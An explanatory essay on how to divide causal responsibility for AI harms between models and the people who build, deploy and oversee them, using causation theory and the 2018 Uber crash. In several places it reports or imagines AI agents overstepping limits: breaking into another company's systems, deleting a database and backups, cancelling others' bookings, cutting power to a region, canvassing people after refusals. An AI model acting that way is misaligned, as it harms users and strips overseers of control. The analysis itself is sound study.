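# Dividing causal responsibility between AI systems and the people who enable them in catastrophe scenarios

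## The question, and the objection that AI cannot act alone

Causal responsibility is the part that a person, organisation or thing plays in bringing about an event. Philosophers, courts and accident investigators each have their own ways of determining it, and all have long experience with harms that several parties cause together. An AI system is harder to place among those parties because it can take steps that nobody specified. Much of the argument over whether AI could cause a catastrophe is about how to assess the role of the people who built the system, gave it access, supplied what it runs on or failed to stop it.

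An invented case shows who those people might be. A power utility buys access to an AI agent, a program that takes a goal in plain language and carries out a series of actions on a computer to reach it. The utility gives the agent credentials to open and close circuit breakers across its region. One January evening, an engineer asks it to bring an overloaded transmission line back within limits. The agent finds that the quickest way to do this is to disconnect nearly every substation the line feeds, and it sends the commands. The substation software should reject so many commands at once, but its supplier left a flaw in that check, so they go through. The regulator skipped that year's inspection, which would have caught the flaw. The grid stays down for three days, and sixty people die.

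The story involves four layers. The first is the model, the trained AI system. The second includes the company that trained it (the developer) and the utility that put it to work (the deployer). The engineer who typed the request (the user) also belongs to this layer because he works for the utility. The third is the infrastructure the model acts through, here the breakers and the supplier's software. The fourth is the institutions that oversee the other three, namely the regulator, the courts, and the legislature that sets the regulator's budget. Every person and organisation in these layers is a human enabler, meaning one whose act or omission made the AI system's harmful act possible. Nobody in the story wanted a blackout, and the term is not an accusation.

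### Four questions about one blackout

The blackout had several but-for causes, meaning things without which it would not have happened: the agent's commands, the utility's credentials, the flaw, and, if the supplier would have made the repair in time, the skipped inspection. Philosophers have formal tests for harder cases, and some for how much each cause counts. A cause does not need intentions, so the model counts as a cause of the blackout just as ice can be a cause of a car crash.

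Moral blame depends on what people knew and what they could have done about it, so it can differ from causal responsibility. Suppose the utility's chief engineer had warned in writing against giving the agent direct control, and a vice-president overruled her to save the cost of a night crew. Most people would blame him first, even though the programmer's honest slip at the supplier, which two reviewers also missed, was just as necessary to the blackout. The economist John Quiggin gives a real example in *We don't need to panic about AI* (2026). When outages at the telecom companies Telstra and Optus left many Australians unable to reach the emergency number, he recalls, the public held the corporations responsible and no one blamed their computers.

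A further question is who must pay, which depends on law and contract. If the supplier's contract caps its liability at the price of the software and a statute shields the regulator from lawsuits, the bill goes to the utility and then to its insurer, which had no part in the blackout.

Where the blackout could best have been prevented is a further question. The cheapest fix was probably in the supplier's code, since a working check would also have stopped a hacker or a tired human operator from sending the same commands. A regulator overseeing forty utilities might do even more good with one round of inspections. Neither the supplier nor the regulator carries most of the blame. The model cannot deserve blame or pay compensation, but the best intervention could still have been for its developer to train it to ask before cutting off a city. Dan Davies, who writes about financial regulation,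 has this question in mind when looking for the "regulatable surface" of AI agents in *a bad tool always blames the workman* (2026).

People's views about who should prevent a harm can also change while its causes stay the same. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that in the early decades of the car, people did not think of safety as the manufacturers' responsibility. That view did not make cars any less a cause of deaths.

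### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019, most writers sorted AI risk into misuse and accident. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added structural risk as a third category, and the three-way division has remained in use.

Misuse means that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they are malicious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples are faked video for political disruption and drones used as mobile bombs. A person with a bad aim uses AI as a tool, and it works as he wants, so the natural remedy is to change his motives or keep the tool out of his hands. Accident risk covers harm from systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were already worried in 2019 about AI in energy systems. In accidents the engineer means well, and the remedy is more care and competence from the engineer, or a system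 whose workings people can understand and which copes better with new conditions.

They objected that both categories cover only the last step in the causal chain. Technology can also do harm by changing the situation in which people choose. On one reading of the First World War, which historians still debate, European railways helped to bring it on because interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. Similarly, AI that makes submarines easier to track could lead a state to fear losing its ability to strike back, and so to strike first in a crisis, starting a war that might involve no AI.

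Structural risk assumes many actors, each behaving sensibly given what the others do. A risk is structural if changing any one actor's behavior would leave the danger about the same, whereas such a change would reduce the danger from misuse or accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

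The blackout shows how rough these categories are. It looks like an accident. If every utility in the country was cutting its night crews to keep up with its rivals, it also looks structural, because some other utility would have had the blackout sooner or later. The agent brought the line back within limits, so it did not malfunction in any ordinary sense. Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate category, misalignment, for cases where no user has bad intentions and the system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command failed to capture what people wanted. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes a similar but harmless case, in which an AI agent got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's bookings.

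The labels also mix up cause and blame. In the discussion under the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter points to disasters caused by negligence, which nobody intends but which are still somebody's fault. These fit neither "accident" nor "misuse" well. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that "accident" can carry plenty of blame when a company has put a product on the market. For example, people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and blame Boeing for them. He thinks "structural" is the label that suggests nobody in particular was in the wrong. So a person who classifies the blackout as "structural" may unintentionally excuse the vice-president.

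### The objection and its three versions

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and there was much talk in the news of AI "going rogue." The columnist Michael Hiltzik (2026) thought the alarm was misplaced, writing in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* that "nothing AI does happens entirely on its own." He cited research from the think tank RAND on how much human action an extinction would take, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blamed the break-in on the people who failed to set up safe tests.

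Mitchell's remark answers the question of blame. The "cannot act alone" objection is that arguments for AI catastrophe fail because an AI needs people to do harm. This is a claim about how likely the harm is, which takes more to establish. Suppose an analyst is estimating the odds of the blackout a month ahead, and she learns that the agent cannot open any breakers unless the utility hands over credentials. Her estimate should fall if the utility is likely to withhold them. If the utility handed them over last week, her estimate should stay the same, though she now knows whom to contact. The same test applies to each version of the objection, which is whether people are likely to withhold what the AI needs.

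The physical dependence version of the objection is that AI cannot act alone because it needs people to build it, power it, repair it and carry things out in the world. In *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, Gyges (2026) argues that people who dislike what an AI is doing can turn it off, because today's systems run on electricity, hardware and maintenance that people provide around the clock. Gyges would reach a different conclusion about an AI that could get its own power, parts and guarded warehouse, but thinks such an AI is a long way off.

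In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus argues that an AI would have trouble carrying out its plans. Without a body, it would have to persuade, bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, and people are hard to control, however clever the AI is. Elkus uses the military theorist Clausewitz's word "friction" for the obstacles that plans meet in practice. His examples include Vladimir Putin, who had a dictator's power over a large state when he planned the invasion of Ukraine but still depended on informants and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. Public health bodies could not get Americans to wear masks, despite having extensive data and staff. Uber and Lyft drivers worked together to trick the software that managed them into raising fares. Elkus objects that in catastrophe scenarios only the humans face friction, though he grants that his argument does not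 decisively refute those scenarios.

Some made-up numbers show how much a plan's chance of success can depend on whether the AI can keep asking after a refusal. Suppose a plan needs ten people, each with a 50 percent chance of agreeing. If the AI can ask only one person for each role, and their choices are independent, the plan works about once in a thousand times. Now suppose that only one person in ten would agree, but the AI can approach up to thirty candidates for each role. It then fills all ten roles about 65 percent of the time, as long as none of the eighty or so people who refuse raises the alarm. To justify a lower risk estimate, a defender of Elkus's argument would have to show that the harmful plans need many knowing helpers, or that refusals tend to expose them. A defender of Gyges's argument would have to show that somebody would notice in time and be willing to shut the AI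 off, and that AI will depend on people for the whole forecast period. Gyges acknowledges that people have forgotten to turn off some AI systems and failed to watch others, and recommends supervising AI as people do airlines and power plants, which is advice about where to focus prevention.

On the delegated access version of the objection, AI has only the power that people choose to give it, and people can withhold that power. Its main defenders, Narayanan and Kapoor, distinguish capability from power and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that capability will probably keep growing without limit. A catastrophe would need two further steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. Narayanan and Kapoor think people should block the first step. Those who fear superintelligence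 doubt that anyone can, so they try to make powerful systems safe.

Their reason is that organisations give a system access to consequential decisions only after it has proved reliable in less critical ones. A robot that breaks traffic laws or steals when told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible would be sent back for redesign long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They would give each system the least access its task requires, monitor it, and install circuit breakers, which are software rules that halt operations when a safety threshold is crossed. They prefer these measures to having a person approve every action, because they expect that practice to become rubber-stamping or to lose out to less safe competitors.

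They acknowledge that competition could upset this by pushing companies to deploy AI with too little oversight. Handing over whole tasks from end to end will also be a constant temptation, although they expect the resulting errors to discourage it. Their analysis excludes military AI. They returned to the subject in September 2026, after the break-ins. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) presents their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity world and an AI safety community that mostly saw a crisis of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

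This version lowers the risk if people do withhold access, and the record so far is mixed. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were built for unconstrained environments, and most of those could act, for example by browsing the web or controlling a computer. Raghavan and Schneier write that agents now work inside real accounts with real credentials, and that fewer people have to agree before a powerful person gets what they want. Download counts are weak evidence about power grids, since a utility may be far stricter than someone booking a gym class. But a catastrophe might need only one lax deployer, so anyone defending this version has to account for careless deployers as well as average ones. They also have to show that good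 behaviour in small tasks predicts good behaviour in large ones, even from a system that behaves well only while being tested, and that an AI cannot break into systems nobody gave it access to. Showing only that people *could* have refused access supports putting the duty on deployers, but it doesn't show that the risk is lower.

According to the mere tool version of the objection, AI is not an agent, so whatever it does is something people did with it. The strongest form of the argument is that a machine has no will, and therefore no evil will, and that talk of rebellion hides the choices of the people who selected its training data, wrote its instructions and connected it to other systems. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, warns that the more we humanise these systems, the more easily their makers escape responsibility. Anika Collier Navaroli argues similarly in Columbia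 Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), and quotes the Associated Press telling journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand." Davies likens an agent to an office macro, a recorded series of operations triggered by one keystroke, and finds the problems of regulating agents very similar to ones he has already met with bank software.

This objection is mostly about blame, and people who hold it can still think the danger is serious. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) is subtitled "But they still pose risks." To lower the estimate of the danger, a defender has to show that because an AI has no will, it will not do serious harm that nobody asked for. That argument has to account for an incident in April 2026, reported by Raghavan and Schneier, in which an agent on a routine company task ran into a problem, tried to solve it, and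 ended up deleting the company's database and every backup.

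## Tests for whether something is a cause, and for how much

Most courts and many philosophers start from the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. David Hume gave a version of it in 1748. Joseph Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, which governs lawsuits by injured people. The test worked for the blackout because each party's contribution was necessary. In other cases it yields too many causes or too few.

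The but-for test finds too many causes, and most of them are background conditions that people take for granted. Every house fire needs oxygen, but no fire inspector would give oxygen as the cause. The test also picks out remote events in long causal chains. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) recounts an Irish case of 1877 in which a lit match set fire to a cask of rum aboard a ship. The ship burned, the insurer Lloyd's lost a great deal of money, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. He would have lived if nobody had lit the match, yet the court refused to treat the match as a cause of his death. Failures to act add more causes. If a hospital has 100 doctors and the one assigned to a patient forgets to give him his medicine, the test also counts the other 99 doctors' failure to give it. After an AI catastrophe, it would pick out everyone who could have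 shut the system down, along with the inventors of the transistor.

The but-for test misses causes when something else would have produced the same outcome. Suppose an arsonist drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes, and either would have been enough to burn it down. The forest would still have burned if either one had been absent, so by this test neither caused the fire. The test also fails in what philosophers call preemption, where one cause produces the outcome before another can. In their stock example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect, so the bottle would have broken anyway, and Suzy's throw doesn't count as a cause. By the same test, a company's release of a dangerous system doesn't cause a catastrophe if a rival's release a month later would have led to the same catastrophe.

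### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* contains the most influential repair. It uses a causal model, which is a list of variables and a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. The equations also determine what would happen if somebody set a variable to a different value, written X ← x′. The modeler takes some things as given and leaves them outside the model, such as the oxygen in the air.

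The definition has gone through three versions. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses the latest because it is the simplest to state. It comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Let X be the candidate cause, which may be one fact or several taken together, let x be its actual value, and let φ be the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

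1. X = x and φ both really happened.
2. There is another value x′, and a set W of other variables whose actual values were w, such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words, if we change X and freeze the variables in W as they actually were, the outcome does not occur.
3. X contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the second condition.

If W is empty, the second condition is just the but-for test. Freezing variables makes Suzy's throw count as a cause. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if we freeze that fact and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Billy's throw was not a cause, because taking it away leaves the bottle broken whatever we freeze.

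This works only if the model has a variable for whose rock hit the bottle, because otherwise nothing in it distinguishes Suzy from Billy. Halpern compares this to a murder trial, where the side on which the bullet entered may settle which of two gunmen killed the victim. In an AI incident, logs of which credentials an agent used could provide the same kind of evidence. Halpern also accepts that two reasonable models of one event can give different causes. He regards this as a strength because it shifts the debate to which model describes the world better. In an AI incident, it also means that whoever builds the model decides whether to include the regulator.

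*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on the definition. One objection, from Beckers's *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), applies directly to human enablers. Beckers imagines a man who loads a second man's gun. The second man doesn't shoot. A third man, who fires only if the second does not, kills a prisoner with his own gun. Beckers thinks it is plainly wrong to say that the loader caused the death, but under the 2015 definition the loading is part of a cause, because the prisoner would have lived if the first gun had been empty and the second man had pulled the trigger. Similarly, a company that gave an agent access it never used could count as part of the cause when a different system did the damage by another route. Beckers's own definition avoids this by requiring an unbroken path of influence from the act to the harm.

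### Degrees of responsibility

A smaller version of the blackout shows how the tests work on an AI case. A contractor gives an AI agent access to a grid's controls (A = 1), the agent issues a harmful command (M = 1), and the operator on duty ignores the alarm (I = 1). The grid fails only if all three happen:

F = A ∧ M ∧ I

Setting any one of A, M or I to 0 makes F equal 0. Each is therefore a but-for cause, and also an actual cause without holding any other variable fixed.

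In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern turn this yes-or-no result into a number. Something that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0, and a cause has a degree of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. For the access, the command and the ignored alarm, k is 0, so each has a degree of 1.

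Their example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his six voters could have reversed the result, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If he wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. The degrees add up to 6 in the close election and less than 2 in the landslide, so they are not shares of a fixed total. A developer's degree of 1 therefore does not rule out responsibility for the operator, and an AI and a contractor can both be fully responsible in this sense.

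Now suppose that a second contractor has also given the agent working access. The equation becomes:

F = (A₁ ∨ A₂) ∧ M ∧ I

If the first contractor had refused, the agent would still have had the second contractor's access. One other thing has to change before the first contractor's choice matters, so its degree falls to 1/2, and by the same reasoning so does the second's. The command and the ignored alarm stay at 1. (Chockler and Halpern use the original version of the definition, in which each contractor is a cause by itself. In the 2015 version the two grants of access together form the cause, and each is a part of it.)

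These numbers are more useful for prevention than for blame. Chockler and Halpern point out that if a system's success depends on one component with a degree of 1, the system cannot tolerate that component's failure. Likewise, a degree of 1 for a harm means that one refusal would have prevented it. The delegated access version of the "cannot act alone" objection relies on such refusals. Suppose each contractor refuses a dangerous request nine times in ten. With one contractor, the request fails 90 percent of the time. If there are ten contractors who decide independently and the agent can ask them all, it fails only about 35 percent of the time, because all ten have to refuse.

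Suppose both contractors granted access only because no regulator had forbidden it, and both would have obeyed a rule. Then the missing rule has a degree of responsibility of 1, because a rule would have stopped both contractors. Each contractor still has a degree of 1/2, because refusing alone would not have stopped the other.

The measure is crude, as Chockler and Halpern admit. If one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can hold 999, and another dumps 100 pounds, the porch collapses. It would have held either load alone, so the formula gives both people a degree of 1, though intuitively the first is more responsible. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the variables so that a heavier load could count for more. They also note that a lone voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both score 1, though the second may feel that responsibility is shared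 among more people. They say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

### "If we had not built it, someone else would have"

An AI developer can defend itself by pointing to its rivals. Whether this lowers its degree of responsibility depends on what the rivals did.

If both companies built the system and both versions were in use, each sufficient for the harm, each company's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the rival was only ready to build it, the rival is like an assassin's backup who stands by with poison and never needs to use it. The backup's readiness did not cause the death, so her degree is 0. The assassin who did the poisoning is a cause, and his degree is 1 if we may hold fixed the fact that the backup did nothing. Some would object that holding this fixed is unreasonable, since a ready backup would have acted. We then have to suppose that she was not ready,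 which is one change, so his degree is 1/2. The developer is in the assassin's position, so the defence does not reduce its degree to 0 under either reading.

A degree of responsibility of 1/2, or even 1/100, is a poor excuse, because the degree falls as more people join in, even when each person's conduct stays the same. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter's degree is 1/501. If a thousand companies sold the same dangerous product, each would have a very low degree, though the product would do as much harm as ever. Chockler and Halpern observe that American tort law often does not reduce a defendant's responsibility when there was a second wrongdoer. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and Billy cannot pay, the owner can recover the whole $100 from Suzy.

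Beckers makes a moral argument using a firing squad of ten in which each member is certain that the others will shoot. No single shot makes the death more likely. If people were responsible only for making an outcome more likely, nobody would be responsible for the death, which Beckers finds unacceptable. He therefore also holds people responsible for an outcome they caused if they knew they could have made themselves less likely to be its cause, without making the outcome more likely, and did not. A member of the squad could have done this by not firing, and a developer who is certain that a rival will release the same system could do it by not releasing it.

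A better version of the defence is that the rival would have built something more dangerous. If the developer believes this, it believes that abstaining would make a catastrophe more likely, and Beckers's rule does not require it to abstain. He uses an example to show why reducing the chance of harm should come before reducing the chance of being its cause. An assassin believes that a bomb has a 60 percent chance of going off if he leaves a switch alone and is certain to go off if he flips it. Because of the bomb's odd wiring, flipping the switch also makes him less likely to count as the cause, but he is clearly responsible for the explosion if he flips it. However, the rule compares what a developer did with everything else it could have done, including building the system with stronger safeguards or giving it less access. The claim that a rival would have built something more dangerous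 does not justify rejecting either of those alternatives.

The claim that a rival would have built the system anyway also needs evidence. If the probability was 70 percent, and the rival's version would have been just as harmful, then staying out would have had a 30 percent chance of avoiding the harm. If the claim is true, one company's restraint would not have kept the system from being built, which is a reason for restraint that binds all the companies at once.

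### How one cause stands out from the rest

None of these tests accounts for how people talk about causes. Most people would name one thing if asked what caused the grid failure, and there is a long-running dispute over whether they are entitled to. John Stuart Mill thought that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that we have no right to call one of them alone the cause.

In *Causation in the Law*, H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended the ordinary way of picking out causes. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers 2018) draws two principles from their work. People pick out what was abnormal, such as a short circuit, and they give special weight to human choice. A "free deliberate and informed act or omission of a human being" who exploits a situation that someone else created breaks the causal link to the earlier person. If Anne carelessly spills gasoline and Bob carelessly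 drops a cigarette in it, Anne is a cause of the fire. If Bob throws the cigarette in on purpose, Hart and Honoré say that she is not, even if somebody like Bob was bound to come along.

An AI's choice could not break the chain in the same way under Hart and Honoré's wording, because the act has to be a human being's. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) quotes a longer list of conditions from the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams. The later actor must be old enough to be held responsible, be of sound mind, know fully what he is doing, and not be acting under pressure created by the earlier person's conduct. An AI agent might one day meet the knowledge condition, but the last condition would be much harder to meet, since the developer trained the agent's dispositions and the user gave it the task.

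On the mere tool version of the objection, an AI has no will, so it cannot make a free choice that breaks the causal chain. The chain then runs back to the people who built and deployed it, so this version does not excuse companies, which is the result its defenders mostly want. Arguing that an AI is a free agent, by contrast, comes close to excusing its makers. In criminal law, an enabler whose causal link to the harm is broken can still be guilty as an accomplice, but normally only if someone else has committed the crime. If that someone is a machine that cannot be guilty, there could be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

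Courts may not follow the principle consistently. In *Kennedy (no 2)*, the House of Lords held that a man who supplied a drug did not cause the death of the adult who chose to inject it. *Novus Actus and Beyond* contrasts this with several other decisions. If a police officer shoots at a suspect and kills the hostage the suspect is using as a shield, the officer acts freely enough to be liable for negligence, but the suspect still caused the death. Doctors who negligently treat a stabbing victim can likewise be liable without relieving the attacker of liability. The article argues that courts weigh several considerations, including whether the later act was foreseeable. Foreseeability is also central to proximate cause, tort law's limit on which but-for causes a defendant must answer for. Jane Stapleton, a leading critic of Hart and Honoré, calls judges' appeals to common sense about causation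 "an empty slogan." If she is right, a judge who calls an AI's decision "the real cause" has stated a conclusion without giving reasons for it.

Halpern and Hitchcock formalize the idea of abnormality. They rank possible situations by how normal they are, where "normal" covers both what usually happens and what rules, morals or good engineering require. For each candidate cause, they look at the situation in which that factor is changed and the outcome doesn't happen. If that situation is less normal than what actually occurred, the factor is ruled out as a cause. The more normal it is, the higher the factor ranks as a cause. When a lit match starts a fire, we blame the match rather than the oxygen, because a world without the lit match is ordinary and a world without oxygen is bizarre. In a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out, we might blame the oxygen.

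On their account Anne is always a cause, even when Bob is malicious, but her place in the ranking changes. Her spill ranks above Bob's act if he was merely careless and below it if he was malicious, because malice is a greater departure from the norm than negligence. An AI's choice would be ranked in much the same way. If an agent with a good record issued a strange and destructive command, that command would rank above the contractor's decision to grant it access, though the decision would still be a cause. If everybody knew that such agents sometimes acted destructively, the decision to connect one to a power grid would rank higher instead.

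Norms can also shift in favour of enablers. When few companies give agents control over critical equipment, a company that does so looks like the cause of whatever goes wrong. Once they all do it, the access begins to look like a background condition, as oxygen is for a fire. The equation F = A ∧ M ∧ I does not change, and withholding access would still prevent the failure. A safety law could reverse the shift by making unrestricted access abnormal again. Halpern gives the example of a seat belt that breaks in a crash. A court could judge the belt a cause of the death if it fell short of the legal standard, but would blame the circumstances if it met the standard and broke under extreme force. He concedes that this gives the person building the model a lot of freedom, since a convenient choice of what is normal can make any cause disappear. That person has to argue for the choice, as a lawyer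 would in court. Finding out how people actually rank an AI against its user and developer requires experiments.

The philosopher James Woodward's idea of stability depends less on convention. He argues that we are readier to call something a cause when its effect would have followed in a wide range of circumstances. Halpern and Hitchcock present the idea alongside an example from David Lewis, who imagines writing a recommendation letter that wins one candidate a job. The candidate who would otherwise have got it takes a post elsewhere and displaces someone else, who moves to a third university, meets his future wife there and has a child, who later dies. The letter is a but-for cause of the death, but the link is unstable because a small change almost anywhere in the chain would have broken it.

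Stability lets us examine an AI's part in a harm without settling whether it has free will. Suppose a model's destructive commands cause a grid failure. If the model issues such commands only when three rare faults coincide, the link from its training to the failure is fragile, and the faults deserve attention. If it issues them under many different instructions and on many systems, the link is stable, and the model's "choice" doesn't weaken it.

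An agent that keeps looking for ways around obstacles complicates this, because it can make one causal link more stable and another less stable. If one contractor turns it away, it tries the next, so the harm depends less on any single contractor and more on whatever made the agent pursue that goal. This is a problem for the "cannot act alone" objection. The agent still needs people, but it hardly matters which ones, so a safeguard that relies on one of them refusing is weak.

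### Blame and what the enabler knew

So far the numbers assume that we know all the facts. People who grant access to an AI system have to guess. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected, given what they knew:

degree of blame = Σ dr(s) × Pr(s)

The sum runs over every situation s that the person thought possible before acting. Pr(s) is how likely they thought s was, and dr(s) is the degree of responsibility their act would have in s. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks the live bullets are equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

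Suppose a manager at the contractor is deciding whether to give the agent access. She thinks there is a 2 percent chance that it will issue a harmful command, and that the operator would ignore the alarm one time in four. By her estimates, the grid has a 0.5 percent chance of failing because of her decision, so her degree of blame is 0.005. Now suppose she had an unread test report in her inbox, which showed that the agent issued harmful commands in 20 percent of runs and that operators ignored half the alarms. Had she read it, her degree of blame would have been 0.1, twenty times as high.

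Chockler and Halpern leave open which beliefs to use when calculating a person's degree of blame. They discuss a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that he did not know was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If blame is calculated from what the doctor believed, his degree of blame for the death is 0. A lawyer would say that he should have known, because the danger was in the medical literature, and would calculate blame from what he should have known. Legal scholars have also considered using what a person knows after the event, which usually gives a higher degree of blame. The choice matters for AI companies because calculating blame from actual beliefs would reward a developer for not testing its own model.

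The number leaves out the size of the harm, so even 0.1 may sound mild when the conduct is reckless, as taking a small chance of cutting off a region's power may be. It also leaves out intentions and alternatives, which Chockler and Halpern say any moral verdict would have to consider.

The method works fairly well for enablers who only raise a risk. In another of their examples, a farmer named Joe sprays insecticide, which raises his neighbor Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent. Glenn catches one, which costs him $300. Nobody can tell whether he would have caught it anyway, but a third of the people who catch colds under these conditions do so because of the spray. Joe's degree of blame is therefore 1/3, which suggests that he owes $100. If an AI model raised the yearly chance of some kind of attack by the same amount, and an attack followed, the same arithmetic would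 apply to its developer, though the main difficulty would be measuring the two percentages.

Beckers makes a person's degree of responsibility depend on their beliefs. It combines how much they thought their action raised the probability of the outcome with how much they thought it raised the probability that they would cause the outcome. In his example, two assassins both shoot, one known to be reliable and the other known for nearly always losing his nerve. The reliable assassin is more responsible because he expected to be the only one shooting, and so thought the victim's death depended on him. By the same reasoning, a developer who believes that rivals will build a dangerous system anyway is less responsible than one who believes it has no rivals. This gives companies an incentive to believe they are in a race, which is a good reason to ask what they should have believed.

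Beckers intends his definition to apply to AI systems as well as to people. Philosophers usually require that a responsible agent had control over its action, a condition linked to the problem of free will. Beckers assumes that this condition holds, and counts whatever an AI does as under its control if its program was running correctly. Defenders of the mere tool version would reject this. The assumption matters less than they might fear, because responsibility in his sense is weaker than blame and any number of parties can have it at once. If the agent in the grid example met his conditions, the contractor's degree of responsibility would not fall. Wasserziehr's worry, that treating machines as agents lets their makers escape responsibility, applies to accounts on which responsibility passes from one party to another, as in Hart and Honoré's principle of choice.

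*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects the 2015 definition to a way of modelling what groups of agents can bring about. It proves that a group's choices caused an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy that would have avoided the outcome while everyone else acted as the causal model prescribes. An "agent" here is anything that selects among actions, so the proof doesn't depend on whether agents have minds. In the paper's example, a distracted driver's car approaches an obstacle, a sensor detects it, and the driving assistant brakes, which prevents a collision. The sensor's signal and the assistant's braking are each a but-for cause of the safe outcome, and the driver's inattention makes no difference.

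In the grid example with two contractors, neither could have kept the power on by refusing alone, since the agent could always use the other's access. The power would have stayed on if both had refused. The delegated access version of the objection is therefore right that people, as a group, could have withheld what the AI needed. But to lower the estimate of the risk, its defenders also have to show that the group's members would know about one another, recognise the danger in time and act together.

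## The 2018 Uber test-car death: how accident investigators divide causes

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system. The system was driving, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

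The crash is useful for studying how to divide causes because investigators had the car's data and video from inside the cabin, and could establish what almost everyone involved had done. The car was an early prototype, so the crash is weak evidence of how well self-driving cars work today. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent twenty months on the case. Most of what is known about the crash comes from the agency's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

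### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away and the car was doing 44 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds it switched repeatedly between "vehicle," "bicycle" and "other," its label for unknown objects. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It identified her as fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact.

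By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. Uber was worried that the car would brake violently for nothing, so its engineers programmed the system to wait one second after detecting an emergency. During that second, the system would check the hazard or the operator would take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the second began. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

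The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car's automatic braking would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

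Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although Uber banned phone use at the wheel. She looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

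### Sorting the causes into layers

Uber was both developer and deployer, and Vasquez belongs to the same layer because she was its employee. The investigators' findings fall into the four layers as follows.

| Layer | What investigators found | Place in the NTSB verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly | None of its own |
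| Developer and deployer | Vasquez was watching her phone; Uber had poor risk assessment and rarely checked on its operators | Vasquez's inattention is the "probable cause"; Uber's failings are contributing factors |
| Infrastructure | The Volvo's emergency braking was off; brick paving on the median looked like a path across the road | None of its own |
| Institutions | Arizona required no application for tests with an operator on board; federal safety reports were voluntary | Arizona's weak oversight is a contributing factor |

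The verdict also lists Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. It treats the software's errors only as a risk that Uber should have managed. This fits the version of the "cannot act alone" objection that regards the AI as a mere tool. That view seems right in this case, because Uber's staff had written the rules that discarded Herzberg's tracking history and delayed the brakes.

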